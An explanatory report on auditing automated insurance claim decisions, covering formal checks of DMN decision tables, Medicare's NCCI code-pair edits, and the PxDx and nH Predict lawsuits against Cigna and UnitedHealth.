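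CMS officials described the condition that risk alone may not cause a denial, which needs a slightly different check. The software looks for two claims with the same policy status and amount but different scores, where only one is denied. The four-row table contains no such pair. If row 4 changed from "refer" to "deny", the table would still pass, because it would deny every large claim regardless of score, but it would violate the insurer's constraint.

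### Two faults that a checker finds

One fault is the gap at 0.8 that appears if row 3 reads "above 0.8" while row 2 still reads "below 0.8". When the software sweeps the score axis for small claims on active policies, it reports:

*p* = yes, 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 1,000, *s* = 0.8.

The gap is a single score, so the software has to record whether each range includes its endpoints. Tests with random scores would almost never hit it if scores have many decimal places. But if the insurer rounds scores to two decimals and they are spread evenly, about one small claim in a hundred will fall into it. The table denies nobody in this case, so the constraint still formally holds. However, the claim has no outcome, and what happens to the customer depends on how the next program handles an empty result. An auditor should therefore check for gaps before relying on the proof.

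For the other fault, suppose that the insurer splits row 3 in two:

| Row | Policy active | Amount (euros) | Fraud score *s* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | yes | up to 1,000 | at least 0.8 and below 0.95 | refer |
| 3b | yes | up to 1,000 | at least 0.95 | deny |

The new table has no gaps or overlaps, but row 3b denies claims on active policies. A checker can return a specific example, such as an active policy, a claim for 400 euros and a score of 0.96.

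This example shows that the table permits a forbidden denial, but not that one will ever happen. If the model never scores a 400-euro claim above 0.9, the running system would satisfy the constraint and the checker would have raised a false alarm. An auditor would have to analyse the model itself to know that, and repeat the analysis each time the insurer retrained it. The insurer could much more easily change "deny" to "refer".

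### What the proof assumes and leaves open

The proof applies to the running system only if the insurer uses this version of the table, the policy status is correct, and no other program denies claims. It does not cover what employees do with referred claims.

The proof also assumes that the model returns a score, which it may not do if it times out. To cover this case, an auditor can add "missing" to the permitted scores. The search for gaps will then show that small claims on active policies match no row when the score is missing, and the insurer can add a row that refers them to a person. A similar row would cover scores outside 0 to 1 from a faulty model.

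Even when all these assumptions hold, the model could return 1 for every claim. The insurer would then refer every small claim, and the constraint would still hold. The model could also give high scores only to customers in certain neighbourhoods, who would wait for weeks while others got their money at once. Or it could return 0 for every claim, and the insurer would pay every fraudulent claim under 1,000 euros.

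A proof that allows the score to take any value cannot rule out these outcomes, because they depend on which scores the model returns. Whether a rule such as "refer at most 5% of small claims" holds depends on the model and the claims customers submit, so an auditor has to measure it. The insurer can guarantee some payments through the table, for instance by adding a row that pays all claims up to 50 euros on active policies and starting rows 2 and 3 above 50 euros. This works only because the score no longer affects those claims.

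### Linked tables

A real system usually has several tables, with the output of one feeding into another. Calvanese, Montali and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic DMN*, extended the logic to whole diagrams of S-FEEL tables. In their example, a port uses one table to decide whether a ship may enter and another to decide where it refuels.

Under the refuelling table, a ship refuels outdoors if it may enter the port, is longer than 350 metres and carries more than 0.3 milligrams of cargo residue per square centimetre. But the entry table allows ships between 320 and 400 metres long to enter only if they carry at most 0.25 milligrams per square centimetre, and it has no row for longer ships. No ship can meet all three conditions, so the port never uses the outdoor area. Each table looks reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when software checks, for each output a table lists, whether any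 input to the whole diagram can produce it.

An insurer could have the same problem with "refer". Its final table might list referral as an outcome even though an earlier table removes every claim that the final table would refer. An auditor who read only the final table would wrongly believe that employees review some claims.

The method can also use background facts about the world. The entry table has no row for a ship shorter than 260 metres that sits more than 12 metres deep in the water, so a check of the table alone finds a gap. The port's list of ship types contains no such ship, so the gap disappears once the software has the list. Calvanese, Montali and colleagues proved that software can always complete these checks, in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem, if the background facts are written in a suitably restricted logic.

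The software must use the same free variable for a learned score wherever that score appears. If two tables use the fraud score but have separate variables for it, the checker will consider claims that score 0.1 in one table and 0.9 in the other, and may report violations that can't occur.

### Whole processes

Processing a claim involves more than decision tables. Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), another OMG standard, describes the order in which people and programs carry out tasks. A task in a BPMN diagram can call a DMN table.

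de Leoni, Felli and Montali (2021), in *Integrating BPMN and DMN*, showed how to check such a process exhaustively. They translate the diagram and its S-FEEL tables into a Data Petri net, a network in which tokens move from step to step under conditions on stored data. The possible runs are infinite because an input can be any number. To make the problem finite, the method groups values into ranges that the process treats alike.

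The example is a fictional parcel company. One table sends a parcel by car only if it weighs 5 kilograms or less. A later table requires the owner's consent for parcels that go by car and weigh more than 6 kilograms. No parcel can meet both conditions, so the company never asks an owner for consent. The check finds the table row that can never apply and the task that can never run because it depends on that row.

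The researchers let the parcel weight be any positive number, because an employee weighs the parcels and the process doesn't control the result. A learned score could enter the process in the same way, as any number between 0 and 1. The technique also extends to conditions about the order of events. An auditor could therefore state the insurer's constraint for the whole process: no claim on an active policy reaches the denial letter before an employee reviews it. Checking this constraint would cover any other program in the diagram, which the proof about the four-row table does not.

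As published, the method does not handle decision diagrams with several linked tables, full FEEL, arithmetic in conditions or, in general, whole-number variables. *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes* (Della Penna and Melatti, December 2025) avoids some of these limits by testing instead of proving. Its tool translates a process and its tables into a Java program, runs the program on randomly chosen inputs and records which parts of the diagram the runs reach.

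On the parcel process, 1,000 runs took less than three minutes and reached 75.0% of the steps and 70.6% of the connections between them. On a hospital's process for planning surgery, the figures were 87.5% and 81.5%. Some of the parcel process's shortfall was unavoidable, because no input leads to the request for the owner's consent. But the coverage figures do not distinguish unreachable steps from steps the random inputs happened to miss.

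Della Penna and Melatti acknowledge that any error their tool reports is real, but that it may miss some. The tool can run enough tests to make a missed error unlikely, which may be enough for many purposes but does not prove that a hard constraint holds.

Two tables in their parcel example also show why checking each table separately is useful. Both are labelled Unique, but both end with a row that matches everything. A parcel of type "large" matches both row 2, which gives a length of 1, and the last row, which gives −1. This overlap makes the table invalid under the Unique policy. The tests still run normally because the Java program tries the rows in order and stops at the first match. A search for overlaps would find the problem immediately.

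### Full FEEL and external functions

All the exhaustive checks above depend on S-FEEL's simple cells. Calvanese, Montali and colleagues point out that full FEEL's user-defined and external functions make it as powerful as a general programming language. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will ever return a particular value, so no checker can find every gap in every full FEEL table. Della Penna and Melatti's tool can run many FEEL expressions that the exhaustive methods exclude, but the user has to supply an input's possible values when the tool cannot determine them.

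An auditor can often get around this by treating the result of any unreadable expression as a free variable, just like the score. Suppose the FEEL loop totals a customer's claims over the past year, including the current one. The checker can ignore the loop and let the total be any amount from zero upwards. If the constraint holds for every total, it holds whatever the loop computes, even if the loop contains a mistake.

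Checking the table without reading the loop produces more false alarms. For example, the table might have a row, left over from an old test, that denies claims above zero when the year's total is zero. The checker would report a violation, although that row can never apply if the total includes the current claim. The insurer could remove the alarm by adding as background knowledge that the total includes the current claim, but the auditor would then have to read the loop to confirm this.

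## Medicare's published tables of code pairs

Medicare has used tables like these to decide claims since January 1996, when CMS introduced the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI). Doctors and hospitals bill Medicare using a five-character code for each service. Some services are normally part of others, so a surgeon who bills for removing a skin lesion and also for closing the wound is charging twice for the same work. The NCCI tables list pairs of codes that Medicare won't usually pay for together, and software automatically denies one of the two. CMS's *Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Correspondence Language Manual* (2026) explains that this is automated because "no further clinical judgment is needed to deny a claim".

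Private insurers use comparable lists, such as Cigna's list of procedures and accepted diagnoses. Anyone can download Medicare's tables after accepting a licence from the American Medical Association, which owns many of the codes. Because the tables contain only rules and no learned score, they are a good test of what an outsider can check in such a system.

### What a row contains

CMS calls each row a procedure-to-procedure edit. CMS's *How to Use the Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI) Tools* (2022) explains the columns, and Revenue Cycle Advisor, a publication for medical billing staff, reproduces an example from CMS's guide:

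| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Column one code | 26020 | draining a tendon sheath in the hand |
| Column two code | 26185 | removing a sesamoid, a small bone in the thumb or finger |
| In existence before 1996 | blank | the row is newer than that |
| Effective date | 19980101 | the row applies from 1 January 1998 |
| Deletion date | * | CMS has not deleted it |
| Modifier indicator | 1 | a modifier can bypass the row |
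| Rationale | CPT "separate procedure" definition | the general reason for the pair |

A modifier is a two-character code that a doctor adds to explain the circumstances of a service. If a pair's indicator is 0, no modifier can get the second code paid. An indicator of 9 means the pair has no active edit.

The rationale in this row refers to procedures that doctors should not bill separately from a related procedure performed through the same incision. CMS sorts its reasons into broad categories like this one. It also assigns each row a more detailed identifier that points to a worked explanation, but gives those identifiers only to the contractors that process Medicare claims.

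### One pair with and without a modifier

Suppose that a surgeon bills 26020 and 26185 for the same patient on the same day:

1. The software finds the pair in the table and checks that the row was in force on the date of the operation.
2. It reads the indicator, which is 1, and looks for a modifier that can bypass the edit.
3. If there is none, Medicare pays for 26020 and denies 26185.
4. If the surgeon has added modifier 59, which marks a distinct procedure, both codes pass this check.

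As DMN rows, the pair looks like this:

| Row | Column one code | Column two code | Date of service | Valid modifier | Outcome for column two code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26020 | 26185 | from 1 January 1998 | no | deny |
| 2 | 26020 | 26185 | from 1 January 1998 | yes | continue |

"Continue" means the code goes on to Medicare's other checks. If the designer makes "Continue" the default output, row 2 is unnecessary and each active CMS row becomes a single DMN row. A pair with an indicator of 0 has a dash in the modifier column.

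"Valid modifier" needs its own rule because not every modifier works with every code. For example, CMS's *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04* (2026) tells contractors to ignore modifier 59 on office visits and certain other services.

An auditor can treat the modifier as a free variable, like the fraud score in the insurer's table. If a pair has an indicator of 0, Medicare denies the second code whatever modifier the doctor enters. CMS says that the people who hear appeals should also never pay both codes of such a pair if it is correctly coded. If the indicator is 1, the outcome depends on what the doctor writes on the claim.

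The doctor can't bill the patient for the denied service, even if the patient has signed a notice accepting that Medicare may not pay. The contractor attaches a standard reason code to the denial, so the doctor can tell that a code pair caused it.

### Millions of rows, updated every quarter

The July 2026 files on CMS's *Medicare NCCI Procedure to Procedure (PTP) Edits* page contain 2,633,389 rows for doctors and other practitioners and 1,864,729 for outpatient hospitals. Fewer pairs are in force, because CMS keeps deleted rows in the files with their deletion dates. At the end of 2001, for example, the files contained 199,942 pairs, but only 123,316 remained after auditors excluded those deleted before 2001 or retroactively during that year.

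CMS also publishes lists of each quarter's changes. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *April 2026 NCCI edit files now available* (2026) reports more than 3,750 new pairs and more than 4,800 deletions in April. The July update was smaller. *CMS's July NCCI update adds 2,199 practitioner edit pairs* (2026), from the medical coding website HCC Buddy, counts 2,199 additions and 708 deletions in the practitioner table. Of the new pairs, 424 had an indicator of 0. The practitioner files grew by 2,201 rows between April and July, which fits HCC Buddy's count of additions. Another version took effect on October 1.

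These tables are over a thousand times longer than the ones in the lending experiment, but many of the checks are easier. Codes are exact values rather than ranges, so software can sort the rows by pair and compare their dates. Auditors can usefully check for pairs that appear in both orders. CMS sometimes reverses a pair by deleting the old row and adding a new one with the codes swapped. If both rows were in force on the same day, each code would block payment for the other, and the doctor could be paid for neither.

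### Caps on quantity, some of them secret

NCCI also includes medically unlikely edits, which cap the units of a service that a provider can normally bill for one patient in one day. The cap for an appendectomy is one, because a person has only one appendix. In April 2026 CMS cut the cap for obesity counselling from two 15-minute units to one.

A row in these tables contains the code, the cap, a reason and an indicator showing how the cap works:

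| Indicator | How the contractor applies the cap |
|---|---|
| 1 | to each line of the claim separately |
| 2 | to the whole day, as an absolute limit based on policy |
| 3 | to the whole day, based on clinical benchmarks, with exceptions for documented medical need |

If a claim line exceeds its cap, the contractor denies the entire line, including the units within the cap. The doctor can then appeal, and for indicators 1 and 3 the contractor can pay for extra units that were medically necessary and correctly billed.

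CMS does not publish every cap. GAO's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2013) counted 20,750 published caps and 4,150 unpublished ones, so about one in six was unpublished. The unpublished caps covered services that providers had billed fraudulently or abusively, and CMS withheld them so that providers could not bill right up to the limit. CMS sent only the published caps to medical societies for comment. In its 2026 manual, CMS still tells contractors to keep unpublished values confidential.

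Keeping a cap secret may be a sensible way to deter fraud, but outsiders then can't check whether the cap is reasonable or whether a contractor applied it correctly. A doctor whose claim for seven units fails learns only that the cap is below seven. Contractors may also set stricter caps, so even a claim within the published cap may fail.

GAO also found that the software was checking each claim line separately, although CMS had designed the caps as daily limits. Nobody could have seen this in the tables. If the cap was five, a provider could bill five units on each of two lines, and both would pass. Of the $23.9 billion Medicare paid in 2011 for services with secret caps, about $14 million was for services above the caps with no explanation on the claim. GAO's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2012) had already found $8.6 million in payments above quantity limits for fiscal 2010. CMS later added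 the indicator and began applying many caps to the whole day.

### Withdrawing a mistaken rule

In 2025 CMS added rows that paired the code for giving a COVID-19 vaccine with the codes for giving flu, pneumococcal and hepatitis B vaccines. Medicare could therefore deny payment for giving a flu shot if the patient got a COVID-19 shot at the same visit. CMS withdrew the rows that October, retroactive to July 1, and issued replacement files. It told contractors to reprocess the affected claims within 30 business days and pay them where its other rules allowed.

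A contractor could find these claims by searching for the listed codes and dates, without working out why the software had denied each one. CMS did much the same in 2023, when it withdrew pairs that had blocked payment for some laboratory drug tests.

The official notices give different start dates for the vaccine problem. CMS gives July 1, 2025. The contractor Noridian's notice, *Expedited Implementation of January 2026 NCCI PTP Edits for COVID Vaccine Administration*, gives October 1, and Noridian promises to adjust claims only from that date. A clinic that gave a patient two vaccines in August would qualify for an adjustment under CMS's notice but not under Noridian's. The clinic could use the effective date in the published table to challenge a refusal.

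Contractors don't normally look for old claims after an update. CMS's *Quarterly Update to the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI) Procedure-to-Procedure (PTP) Edits* (2026) tells them to adjust claims that someone brings to their attention, but not to search their files for claims where they should recover or make a payment. A doctor who doesn't read the list of changes may therefore miss out on payment.

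### Did contractors apply the tables correctly?

The inspector general of the US health department, which includes CMS, tested this by comparing the code pairs with all Medicare claims from 2001 for doctors' services, laboratory tests and similar care, more than a billion claim lines in all (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative*, 2003). Medicare had paid for 17.3 million services that involved an active pair. According to the table, it should have denied 278,701 of them, or 1.6%.

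Wrong payments were a small share of the payments involving pairs, but these figures don't support the inspector general's conclusion that the edits had stopped 98% of the payments they should have stopped. The 17.3 million were services that Medicare had paid for, including those with valid modifiers, so the calculation leaves out the claims that the edits denied.

Many of the 278,701 payments were probably correct anyway. If the two codes arrived on different days, the contractor could pay for both and reduce one payment to allow for the other. The inspector general asked one contractor to explain a random sample of 100:

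| Explanation | Services |
|---|---|
| The contractor had adjusted the payments correctly | 64 |
| The contractor had in fact denied the service | 5 |
| The contractor's system accepted a modifier on a pair that did not allow one | 27 |
| Staff made a mistake in a manual review | 4 |

The 27 system errors were payments that the hard constraint on pairs with an indicator of 0 should have blocked. An auditor who read only the table would have concluded that these payments were impossible. A single contractor's sample can't show how common the fault was nationally.

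The latest file is also not enough for re-running old claims. It goes back to 1996, but CMS can change a row's modifier indicator without changing its effective date, so the inspector general needed separate lists of those changes to work out which rule had applied. An outsider checking an old denial should use the file from the same quarter as the denial.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has its own NCCI tables. CMS publishes them on its *Medicaid NCCI Edit Files* page but tells the states, which run the programme, to process claims with separate files from another portal. The public can read the rules but can't confirm from the download that a state has loaded the right version.

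For *Inconsistencies in State Implementation of Correct Coding Edits*, the HHS Office of Inspector General asked every state to process a set of test claims and received the results in November 2014. Some states had not fully implemented the edits four years after the deadline, and most did not use all of them correctly. The inspector general could find these faults without inspecting any state's software because the right answers were already in the tables.

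### Was the modifier justified?

Someone has to read the medical record to check that the doctor performed two distinct services, because a modifier on the claim doesn't prove it. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this for a sample of 341 code pairs that had bypassed the edits in fiscal 2003. Its report, *Use of Modifier 59 to Bypass Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative Edits* (2005), estimated that 40% of such pairs did not meet Medicare's requirements, at a cost of $59 million.

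In 15% of pairs, the services were not distinct. Another 25% had inadequate documentation, which is weaker evidence of a wrong payment, since a doctor may have performed a separate service and recorded it badly. The data are more than 20 years old, so these rates may be different now.

Among the services that were not distinct, the most common pair was bone marrow biopsy and bone marrow aspiration, with 13 of the 62 cases in the sample. Medicare pays for both only if the doctor performs them through different incisions or at different sessions. In all 13 cases, the doctor had used the same incision at the same session. The claims carried a modifier that the table allowed, so the table did not require the software to deny them.

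The inspector general also found that in 11% of pairs, doctors had attached modifier 59 only to the first code, although Medicare's manual told them to attach it to the second. Software could have caught this error, but contractors paid anyway. CMS said it could not add an automatic check at the time. The inspector general closed its recommendation for such a check as unimplemented in January 2024, and contractors such as Palmetto GBA now accept the modifier on either code.

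No such change to the software would have caught the bone marrow claims. Contractors could have found them by reviewing medical records, but only 11 of 56 carried out any reviews of modifier 59 between 2002 and 2004. Three of those reviews covered providers who billed the bone marrow pair with the modifier, and the error rates were nearly 100%.

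## Cigna's list of accepted procedures and diagnoses

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, checks some claims with software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". PxDx compares a service with the patient's diagnosis, unlike Medicare's published code pairs, which compare one service with another. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that service, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the software flags the claim for denial as not medically necessary, and a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, signs the denial.

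By all published accounts, people at Cigna wrote this list, and no learned model is involved. Patients have still sued over it, and their case depends mostly on what the medical directors did before signing denials.

### How PxDx decides a claim

Cigna (2023) wrote in a press release that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, that it covers only for specific diagnoses. Cigna runs this check after the patient has had the treatment. It accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests, according to a company fact sheet.

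The part for vitamin D tests would look like this as a decision table:

| Row | Procedure | Diagnosis code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vitamin D test | on the list for this test | pay |
| 2 | vitamin D test | not on the list | flag for denial |

Each of the other procedures would need its own two rows, and a default output would send everything else to Cigna's other checks. An auditor could easily confirm that this table has no gaps or overlaps.

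The patient's doctor supplies the diagnosis code, though. Cigna writes that after a denial, the doctor can resubmit the claim with an updated code and the system will pay it automatically. This helps if the clinic picked the wrong code. It also means that, as with Medicare's modifiers, the outcome can depend on what the doctor writes on the claim, even if nothing about the patient has changed.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna seems to be right that PxDx is not AI, so a law that covered only AI might not apply to it.

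### What the list was for

Cigna says it built PxDx to pay doctors faster. It reports that 94% of the claims that go through the check are paid automatically and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. It describes another purpose of the list, which was to make it worthwhile to deny small claims. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped to develop the list, said Cigna used to pay many small claims without question because reviewing them cost more than paying them. According to former executives, a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, since a nurse and then a medical director had to look at the claim. With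 PxDx, doctors could deny claims in bulk with an electronic signature.

According to ProPublica, Cigna was paying every claim in 2014 for a test of the autonomic nerves, which control functions such as heart rate and sweating. Cigna added the test to the list after an internal presentation estimated that the company would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered and save about $2.4 million. The presentation also warned of "a negative customer experience".

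Faster payment can't have been the main reason in this case, because Cigna was already paying for the test without review. But this is only one test out of about 50, and an insurer may have good reason to stop paying for tests that don't help patients. Muney said the list was meant to stop care that Cigna considered unneeded or harmful. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, not to its own profits.

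### An average of 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

These figures are compatible with Cigna's. If PxDx pays 94% of claims automatically, 300,000 denials imply that at least 5 million claims went through it in those two months. PxDx can pay most claims quickly and correctly even if doctors barely look at the rest.

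A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the company's doctors "click and submit" and that denying 50 claims took 10 seconds. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give ProPublica details.

An average can't show how a doctor handled a particular claim. A doctor who spent a minute on one claim in 60 and 0.2 seconds on each of the others would also average 1.2 seconds, but the other 59 patients would have had no meaningful review.

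### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. By June 2024, six plaintiffs wanted to represent everyone with a similar denial. They alleged that Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that it used PxDx to decide instead. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case.

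Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* in 2025. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The order therefore does not establish how Cigna's doctors reviewed claims.

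Drozd did look at evidence on one question, whether PxDx had handled the plaintiffs' claims at all. For three of them, including Kisting-Leung, he found that it had not. Cigna (2024) had given other explanations for their denials:

| Plaintiff | Treatment | Cigna's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung | two ultrasounds | her plan did not cover the service |
| Thornhill | genetic testing after she found an unusual mole | Cigna had asked for medical records and not received them |
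| Bredlow | IVF | the procedure code was missing or invalid, and PxDx did not apply to the treatment |

A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that no such letters were on file for these three plaintiffs. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence for this. Drozd ruled that the three lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in court, for any claims based on the use of PxDx.

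According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, insurers in several lawsuits alleging algorithm-based denials have denied that an algorithm handled the claims, and plaintiffs can struggle to prove otherwise. If Cigna's system recorded which program flagged each claim, an auditor with access to those records could check whether an algorithm was involved.

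All six plaintiffs did have standing to sue for the unpaid benefits, but Drozd dismissed that part of the case because none of them had identified a plan term that entitled them to the money. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's medical coverage policy, the guidelines Cigna uses to decide claims. The court pointed out that this policy is separate from the plan and may not match it. Cigna says it bases PxDx on its coverage policies, so an auditor could confirm that the list matches a policy exactly and still not know whether it complies with the patient's plan.

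### The claims that survived

Drozd allowed the other three plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, to continue under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans. They argue that Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans' terms. Cigna replied that its doctors used PxDx, so a medical director did make the decision. The judge rejected this reading, under which software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because he found that it conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

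Dababneh and Abbas could also continue under California's unfair competition law. They rely on a state rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that if Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even have supervised the software. Rentsch had sued too late to bring this claim.

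Under either argument, Cigna could lose even if medical experts agreed with every entry on the list, because the plaintiffs object to who made the decision. Auditors can't resolve that objection by checking the table's entries. Cigna has compared PxDx to Medicare's automatic checks, but CMS says openly that it denies code pairs without further clinical judgment, whereas Cigna's plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide.

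The plaintiffs chose not to revise their complaint. In Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), lawyers for the two sides set out their positions. The plaintiffs call the doctors' role "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna answers that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says the evidence will show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

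By August 2026, only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as plaintiffs, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were giving evidence for both this case and *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, a similar case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, and Cigna until January 11, 2027 to respond. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. The court had not yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx broke the law.

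### A recorded review and a real one

An auditor could turn part of the disputed duty into two hard constraints:

1. In the table, a mismatch may lead only to referral, never directly to denial.
2. In the claims system, every denial for lack of medical necessity must follow a logged review by a licensed physician.

The first takes only a look at the output column. Row 2 of the example table would have to read "refer" instead of "flag for denial", and a referred claim would stay undecided until a doctor acted. The second can be written as a formula:

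for every claim *c*: if Cigna denied *c* as not medically necessary, the log contains a review of *c* by a licensed physician, dated before the denial.

Software can check this by matching each denial to the log, and any denial without an earlier review is a violation.

But PxDx as ProPublica describes it might pass both checks. The software could refer every mismatch to a medical director, who could sign 50 denials with one click. If the software then wrote 50 log entries, every denial would have a recorded review, even if the medical director had read none of the claims.

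Auditors could learn more from a log that recorded when the doctor opened each claim, which documents they viewed and when they signed. Fifty signatures in the same second would be strong evidence that nobody had considered the claims individually, unless the doctor had opened them one by one beforehand. Cigna already had some of this information, since ProPublica reports that medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. In May 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna how many PxDx denials each medical director had made and how often patients appealed and won, according to a follow-up report by ProPublica.

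Even a detailed log is better evidence that a review was a sham than that it was thorough. If Cigna required doctors to keep each claim open for at least two minutes, a doctor could open a claim and answer emails instead of reading it. A short review is also not always careless. Cigna argues that its doctors can work quickly because its coverage policies already summarise the medical evidence.

The two sides also disagree about what a doctor has to read. In describing the review, Cigna mentions codes, the coverage policy and basic information from the claim. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records. Software can check whether a doctor opened the patient's record, but not whether the law requires it.

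To judge whether reviews were thorough, other doctors would have to re-examine a sample of the denied claims, much as the HHS Office of Inspector General did for Medicare's modifiers. Successful appeals are weaker evidence because few patients appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial. *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* (Hilton, 2024) reports that the plaintiffs say in their complaint that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims.

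Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain that his doctor suspected was caused by a lack of vitamin D. A blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, in a letter signed by the medical director with 121,000 denials. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one.

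He then took the case to an independent reviewer, who decided seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had given a reason specific to the patient's records, so that review probably involved more than a click. A log would have listed reviews by two licensed physicians, and the independent reviewer disagreed with both.

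## UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is in court over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Cigna's PxDx, by contrast, looks up codes in a fixed list. Patients say UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimates to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth says that only doctors deny care and that those doctors don't rely on the tool.

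The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare. Insurers review this kind of care before or during the stay, so a patient can be denied coverage while still there and must then leave or pay.

*UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) describes two patients. Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing facility that July, saying he could safely leave. He lost several appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke in October 2022 and was supposed to get at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20 days, lost an appeal brought by his wife, and stopped again after 40 days.

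### What nH Predict estimates

The tool, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, which began managing post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million.

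According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates a patient's length of stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went after their stay. A nurse could use this information to order safety equipment for a patient's home before discharge.

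An estimate can be good for planning but bad as a limit on coverage. Suppose five similar patients stayed for 10, 14, 16, 20 and 40 days. The median, 16 days, is a sensible estimate for the next patient, but an insurer that always stopped paying on day 16 would have done so before two of the five left. A better model could narrow the range of stays among patients given the same estimate, but some variation would probably remain because patients with the same diagnosis and age recover at different speeds.

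The records also show how long past patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Some may have left early because their insurer stopped paying.

### How an estimate could lead to a denial

UnitedHealth describes the review of a stay in a skilled nursing facility like this:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses nH Predict to help choose a date for reviewing the stay.
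2. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the facility.
3. The coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators cannot deny care.
4. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the patient and decides.

Even in this account, the estimate influences when UnitedHealth first considers ending coverage, although the company says the coordinator makes the final decision on the date.

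The patients' complaint, which relies partly on reporting by the health news site STAT, alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined or fired those who deviated. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator could then approve extra days for one patient and still meet the target, but only if other patients' stays were shorter than predicted.

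Both accounts could be partly true. A coordinator worried about the target might refer a patient on the predicted date instead of approving another week, and a medical director might then deny the care. The coordinator would not have denied the care, and the medical director might never have seen the estimate, but the patient might have kept their coverage without it.

UnitedHealth was probably denying only that it used nH Predict to decide coverage. In 2025 the court recorded that the company denied "any use" of the tool, but in 2023 a spokesman had called it a guide for families and care providers.

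### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The estates of Lokken and Tetzloff sued in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023, and more patients joined in 2024. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims in the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, but he allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care, and the patients say the company broke that promise.

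Patients normally have to finish Medicare's appeals process before they sue. None of these patients had, but Tunheim excused them from the requirement. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage of appeal, so that no case could reach a court. As in the Cigna case, the judge assumed at this point in the lawsuit that the allegations were true.

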